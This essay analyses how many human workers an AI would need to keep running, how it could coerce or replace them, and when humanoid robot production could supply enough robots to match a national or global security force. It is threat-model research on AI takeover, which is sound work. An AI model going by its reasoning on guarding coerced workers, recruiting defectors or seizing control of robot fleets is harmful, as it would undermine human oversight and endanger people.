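The fewer people an AI needs, the more easily it can control them. At the often-quoted ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people, controlling 20 million workers would take 400,000 guards, while controlling 1,000 would take 20. That ratio comes from whole populations, and forced workers might need closer guarding, but the smaller group would still need far fewer guards. An AI that needed only 1,000 workers might not have to use force at all, because it would need only one person in 8 million to volunteer. For a workforce of 20 million, it would need one in every 415. Cotra therefore thinks that once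 the number falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could matter a great deal.

The workers' bargaining power also depends on how many other people could do their jobs. If 1,000 engineers had skills that nobody else had, they could shut the AI down by refusing to work. But if anyone could do the work by following the AI's instructions through an earpiece, the AI could replace a striker the same day, provided it could find somebody nearby. Better AI could therefore weaken the workers' position even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

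### How much of the economy AI needs

Collier asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. Input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other, offer a way to try. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American tables to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work and it reinvested everything it produced. The calculation looks for the largest growth rate g that satisfies

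x = (A + D + gB)x

where x is the output of each industry, A is the materials and services that industries use up, D is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B is the equipment each industry needs for a given output. With present-day methods and an allowance for construction delays and costlier mining, the economy would double in about 1.2 years.

The table compares the industries' shares of today's American output with their shares in the fastest-growing automated economy.

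| Industry | Share today | Share in the automated economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six industries make up about a tenth of today's economy and would make up over three-fifths of the automated one. Much of the present economy, including restaurants and most shops, could disappear without stopping the machines. An AI that only maintained itself would need less construction and machinery than these shares imply, because it wouldn't have to grow.

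The analysis supports Cotra's view that the chain is much smaller than the whole economy, but it can't show how many people the AI depends on. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even large increases in the cost of mining would hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. But a chip factory without quartz will eventually stop, however little the quartz costs. The tables also combine many firms into each industry. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip-making might hold everything up, the reply was sceptical but acknowledged that a larger industry could hide such a bottleneck. The model also assumes no foreign trade, while the United States buys most of its leading chips from Taiwan.

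Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do would not prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed by machines from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But an AI that wants to be rid of people would still need them for that one task in 20, and production 20 times as large would employ as many people as before.

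The people in the chain also need food, housing and doctors. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how much faster the economy could grow without the buildings and services that exist only for human workers. An AI that still needed millions of workers would have to keep those buildings and services, so the count should include the farmers and nurses who support its technicians.

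Employment figures suggest that Cotra's guess is about the right size. Construction, manufacturing, mining, utilities and transport employ nearly 30 million people in the United States. Many of them do work an AI would never need, but the figure also leaves out workers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the other countries in the supply chain.

### Mapping the chain

Cotra wants researchers to replace such guesses with a detailed map of who and what keeps AI running, and to track how many people that takes over time. They could start by finding out how much of the physical work at TSMC and in power stations is already automated. Lee would watch humanoid robots especially closely, because he expects more specialised machines to keep needing people to work alongside them.

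The map's makers must decide which people to count. Suppose a grid employs 400,000 people and data centres use 5% of its electricity. Counting workers in proportion to electricity use, the data centres need 20,000 of them. But if the grid can't run without most of its staff, the data centres need most of the 400,000. Data centres with their own gas turbines may need no grid workers, but they do need the people who supply the gas. Giving only the proportional figure could greatly understate how much AI depends on people.

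For each link, the map should record how many people work there, how long the next link could keep running without them, and how many others could learn their jobs with an AI's help. Companies could measure part of this by recording how long each power station, data centre and chip factory runs before someone has to intervene in person.

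## How fast robots could take over physical work

The number of people AI systems depend on can fall only as fast as robots become able to do those people's work and factories can make enough robots. Production of humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, roughly tripled in 2026, but most were used for performances, research or producing training data. Some researchers think the number of robots could double in about a year once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies.

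### Robots in late 2026

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which cites the market research firm Counterpoint. The table's first-half figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and each maker's third-quarter figure is calculated from its market share.

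| Maker | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgiBot | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Booster Robotics | not in the top five | about 850 |
| Leju Robotics | 650 | not in the top five |
| All makers | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |

All six companies are Chinese. American makers together sold fewer than 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

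Other counts differ widely. Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* that a Chinese industry body put China's humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 40,000. Outside estimates can also be too low. A consultancy cited in Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* credited Unitree with 4,200 humanoids in 2025, but Unitree's prospectus gives more than 5,500, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

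Of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. Factories buy far more robotic arms, about 570,000 a year, according to an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* In 2024, factories in China installed 295,000 industrial robots, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. Most of these robots stay in one place, so people still bring them parts and repair them.

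Humanoid robots do only a narrow range of paid work. After a year of testing, a Toyota plant in Ontario began using seven humanoids of a model called Digit for tasks such as carrying heavy containers to assembly lines (Tech Newsday's *Toyota deploys humanoid robots in factory* (2026)). Galbot's robots now work regularly in Chinese pharmacies. But most humanoids in industry and warehouses are still in pilot projects, according to Counterpoint. Vision of Humanity cites a Stanford finding that AI-powered robots fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. A factory can choose one task for a robot and arrange the room around it, but a repair crew at a power station has to deal with whatever breaks.

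Shipment figures also include robots that have since broken down. Failure rates and repair costs would be a better guide than sales to how soon robots could replace a repair crew, but manufacturers rarely publish them.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion* describes how physical production could speed up once AI has automated most office work. According to the essay, physical work would change later and more slowly than office work, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect and because companies can copy an AI model almost instantly but have to build every robot. The essay describes a progression from human workers directed by AI to factories run entirely by robots, and eventually to very small machines.

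AI-directed workers would wear cameras and take advice from an AI, much as Lee imagined. The AI would also use what it learned from watching them to reorganise whole factories. This would require no new robots. Forethought estimates that the best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average and the best firms about three times as much, and that the manual workforce could double if people who had lost office jobs joined it. Together these gains come to

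2 × 3 × 2 = 12

and Forethought suggests a rise in output of about tenfold.

Forethought's estimate is probably too high, at least for the first few years. Good firms do well partly because they hire good workers, so multiplying the gain from better firms by the gain from better workers counts some of the same advantage twice. Making ten times as many goods would also take far more steel and electricity, which better instructions can't supply. In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader relays David Manheim's opposite objection, that the best workers may be many times better than average, which would make the estimate too low. Such a large gap seems more likely in skilled repair work than on an assembly line, where the speed of the line limits everyone.

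An AI that directed workers in this way could draw on much more physical output, but it would depend on people just as much as before. It would also have a camera on each worker, and Forethought acknowledges that raising output this way might reduce workers' freedom.

A network of factories would make parts for the machines that build more robots, rather than each robot copying itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because today's equipment is designed for human bodies. Forethought expects growth to accelerate as practice makes robots cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

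Very small machines could build things faster still, just as small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. But these animals, like the algae Yudkowsky and Soares cite, only make more of themselves, so they don't show that anyone could build a general-purpose machine that multiplies as fast.

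### How long the first doubling would take

Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways, both of which assume present-day machinery and plenty of AI able to control it.

One estimate compares the value of factories with what they produce in a year. If a factory worth $1 billion made $1 billion of new factories and machines a year, the stock of factories could double in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, the calculation is

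$5.4 trillion of physical capital ÷ $2.6 trillion of value added a year ≈ 2.1 years

The essay gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip. American manufacturing employs nearly 13 million people, so $2.6 billion would be only about $200 of output per worker. The slip doesn't affect the ratio between the two figures.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen the doubling time slightly. The calculation also ignores labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing machinery, but Forethought thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for this. Forethought also assumes that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, giving six months to a year, which it summarises as "roughly 1 year or less".

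The assumption about management matters most, and it relies on the same comparisons of good and average workers and firms as the tenfold estimate. The calculation also covers only manufacturing, although the mines and power stations that supply it would have to grow too. Binder's input-output tables include those industries and still give a doubling time of roughly a year, so leaving them out may not matter much.

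The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Forethought thinks this is too short, mainly because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of its factory. Suppose a company normally spreads that cost over ten years. If the number of robots has to double in T years, the factory has to pay for itself in T years instead, so its contribution to each robot's price rises by a factor of 10/T. If F is the part of the original $100,000 that pays for the factory, the robot breaks even when

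$240,000 × T = ($100,000 − F) + F × 10/T

If F is $30,000, T is about 1.3 years. Even if the whole price went toward the factory, T would be only about two years.

Building factories in a hurry also costs more. Allowing for both problems, Forethought raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then halves the estimate, back to about a year or less, by assuming that AI could do the planning and design work that might make up half the cost of a robot.

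Forethought gives this second method less weight. One weakness is that the $240,000 figure depends on present wages, which would probably fall as robots multiplied. The assumed robot price is also out of date. Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), probably in part because it sold more small models. No $25,000 robot can do $240,000 of work a year, but one that could would pay for itself in less than six weeks.

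The essay's main text suggests a first doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years.

Binder also expects a slow start. He thinks that if AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because the economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Meanwhile, more people might work in factories, because human labour would still be scarce. An AI planning a takeover would therefore depend on a growing number of human factory workers for part of the build-up.

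### Hands, touch and real-world trials

All these estimates assume robots that can do every physical job. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts such robots will come soon. According to Collier's summary in Asterisk, Brooks argues that human touch is so complex that engineers have no sensors that could record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives some measurements of the gap between human and robot hands. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one of Unitree's robot hands has 94 sensors. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, but the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry only nine.

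The best reply is that people can do a lot with crude hands. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook (two rigid fingers worked by a cable), and that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. A reader of Inference Magazine adds that people learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a very capable AI should do at least as well with the same machine. This supports Cotra's view that software limits robots more than their bodies do. But people usually choose which jobs to give remote-controlled robots, and someone using a hook can still feel the pull of the cable.

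Engineers could also change the work to suit the robots. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable humanoids with clumsy hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs, and Binder suggested attaching tools directly to robotic arms. Both ideas would be easiest in new factories. But the power stations and substations an AI would need at first already exist, and people would have to refit many of them before robots with clumsy hands could take over the maintenance.

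Better hands will also require physical experiments. A computer can suggest where to put the sensors in an artificial skin, but Inference Magazine argues that computer modeling can't fully replace testing the skin through a month of hard use. An AI with enough prototypes could test many designs at once, but each trial would still take a month.

### Factories, parts and repairs

Once a good robot existed, companies would need factories to make it. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant can be quicker. Ford refitted a large plant in Louisville for electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Mitsubishi Motors plans to start making humanoids in Kyoto in early 2027 and eventually produce up to 1,000 a month, according to New Mobility News'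 *Mitsubishi turns engine factory into humanoid robot plant* (2026).

Governments can speed up production considerably in wartime. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once it had. Growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. But the American synthetic rubber industry still took four years to build from almost nothing.

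Denain and Rivière use such cases to estimate how fast production could grow if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027. They think makers could clearly be producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible. They assume that people manage the expansion, so AI might do it faster. Making 10 million a year would take around 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff.

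Parts could hold up production before then. Each joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's speed into force. The world's entire current supply of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière say more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, which would lower the limit to around 170,000. They think suppliers could increase production 10- to 30-fold if demand surged, because reducers are much easier to make than chips.

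Materials pose a similar problem. China produces 90–98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and robot joints, and has tightened export controls since 2025. Forethought replies that resource shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people find substitutes or better ways to mine. That argument works over decades, but an AI or a government trying to build a robot army in three years might not have time to replace its magnet supplier.

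Repairs could slow growth much more, and neither of Forethought's estimates allows for robots that wear out. Doubling every year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 0.69 a year. If robots last L years on average, about 1/L of them wear out each year, so

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ (0.69 − 1/L)

If robots last ten years, their number still doubles in about 1.2 years. If they last two years, doubling takes 3.6 years, and if they last only one, their number shrinks. Binder's calculation includes replacements, but it uses the lifetimes of present-day equipment. In Asterisk, Lee imagined a humanoid that had to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow had worn out. Many broken robots would need only a new part, but somebody would have to fit it.

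### When robots could match a large security force

A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Counterpoint expects makers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If yearly output doubles from there, the total after n years, counting 2026 as the first, is

50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The often-quoted ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants would mean 6.8 million robots for the United States and 166 million for the world. The total number of robots would be 6.35 million at the end of 2032 and would pass 6.8 million early in 2033.

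The table also shows a slower rate, doubling every three years, which is the average Denain and Rivière found across all types of robot. It also includes a faster rate based on the growth expected for 2026.

| Growth of yearly output | Enough for the United States | Enough for the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triples every year | 2031 | 2034 |
| Doubles every year | 2033 | 2037 |
| Doubles every three years | 2041 | 2055 |

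The starting figure matters much less. If the higher Chinese counts are right and true output is twice as large, annual doubling would bring both dates forward by only a year. Doubling every year would mean 800,000 humanoids in 2030, compared with the 510,000 that the market research firm IDC forecasts in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). By 2037 makers would have to produce about 102 million a year, more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes now, and growth could easily slow before then.

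The calculation assumes that robots never wear out. If each lasted five years, the dates for annual doubling would stay the same, because most of the robots would be new. With doubling every three years, the date for the United States would move from 2041 to 2043. But if one robot working around the clock could replace four guards, annual doubling would produce enough robots for the United States by 2031.

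It also leaves out the robots or people needed to repair and supply the force and to run power stations and chip factories. The robots would start out belonging to many companies and governments, mostly in China if production stays there, so an AI or a small group would first have to gain control of them.

The largest uncertainty is whether to count today's robots, since they can't search a house or hold a prisoner. If the first humanoids that can do both arrive in 2030, and makers produce 50,000 that year, then with annual doubling the dates become 2037 for the United States and 2041 for the world. But if Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good software, an update could make many of the older ones useful, and the delay would be much shorter. If the problem is their hands, makers would have to replace or rebuild the robots.
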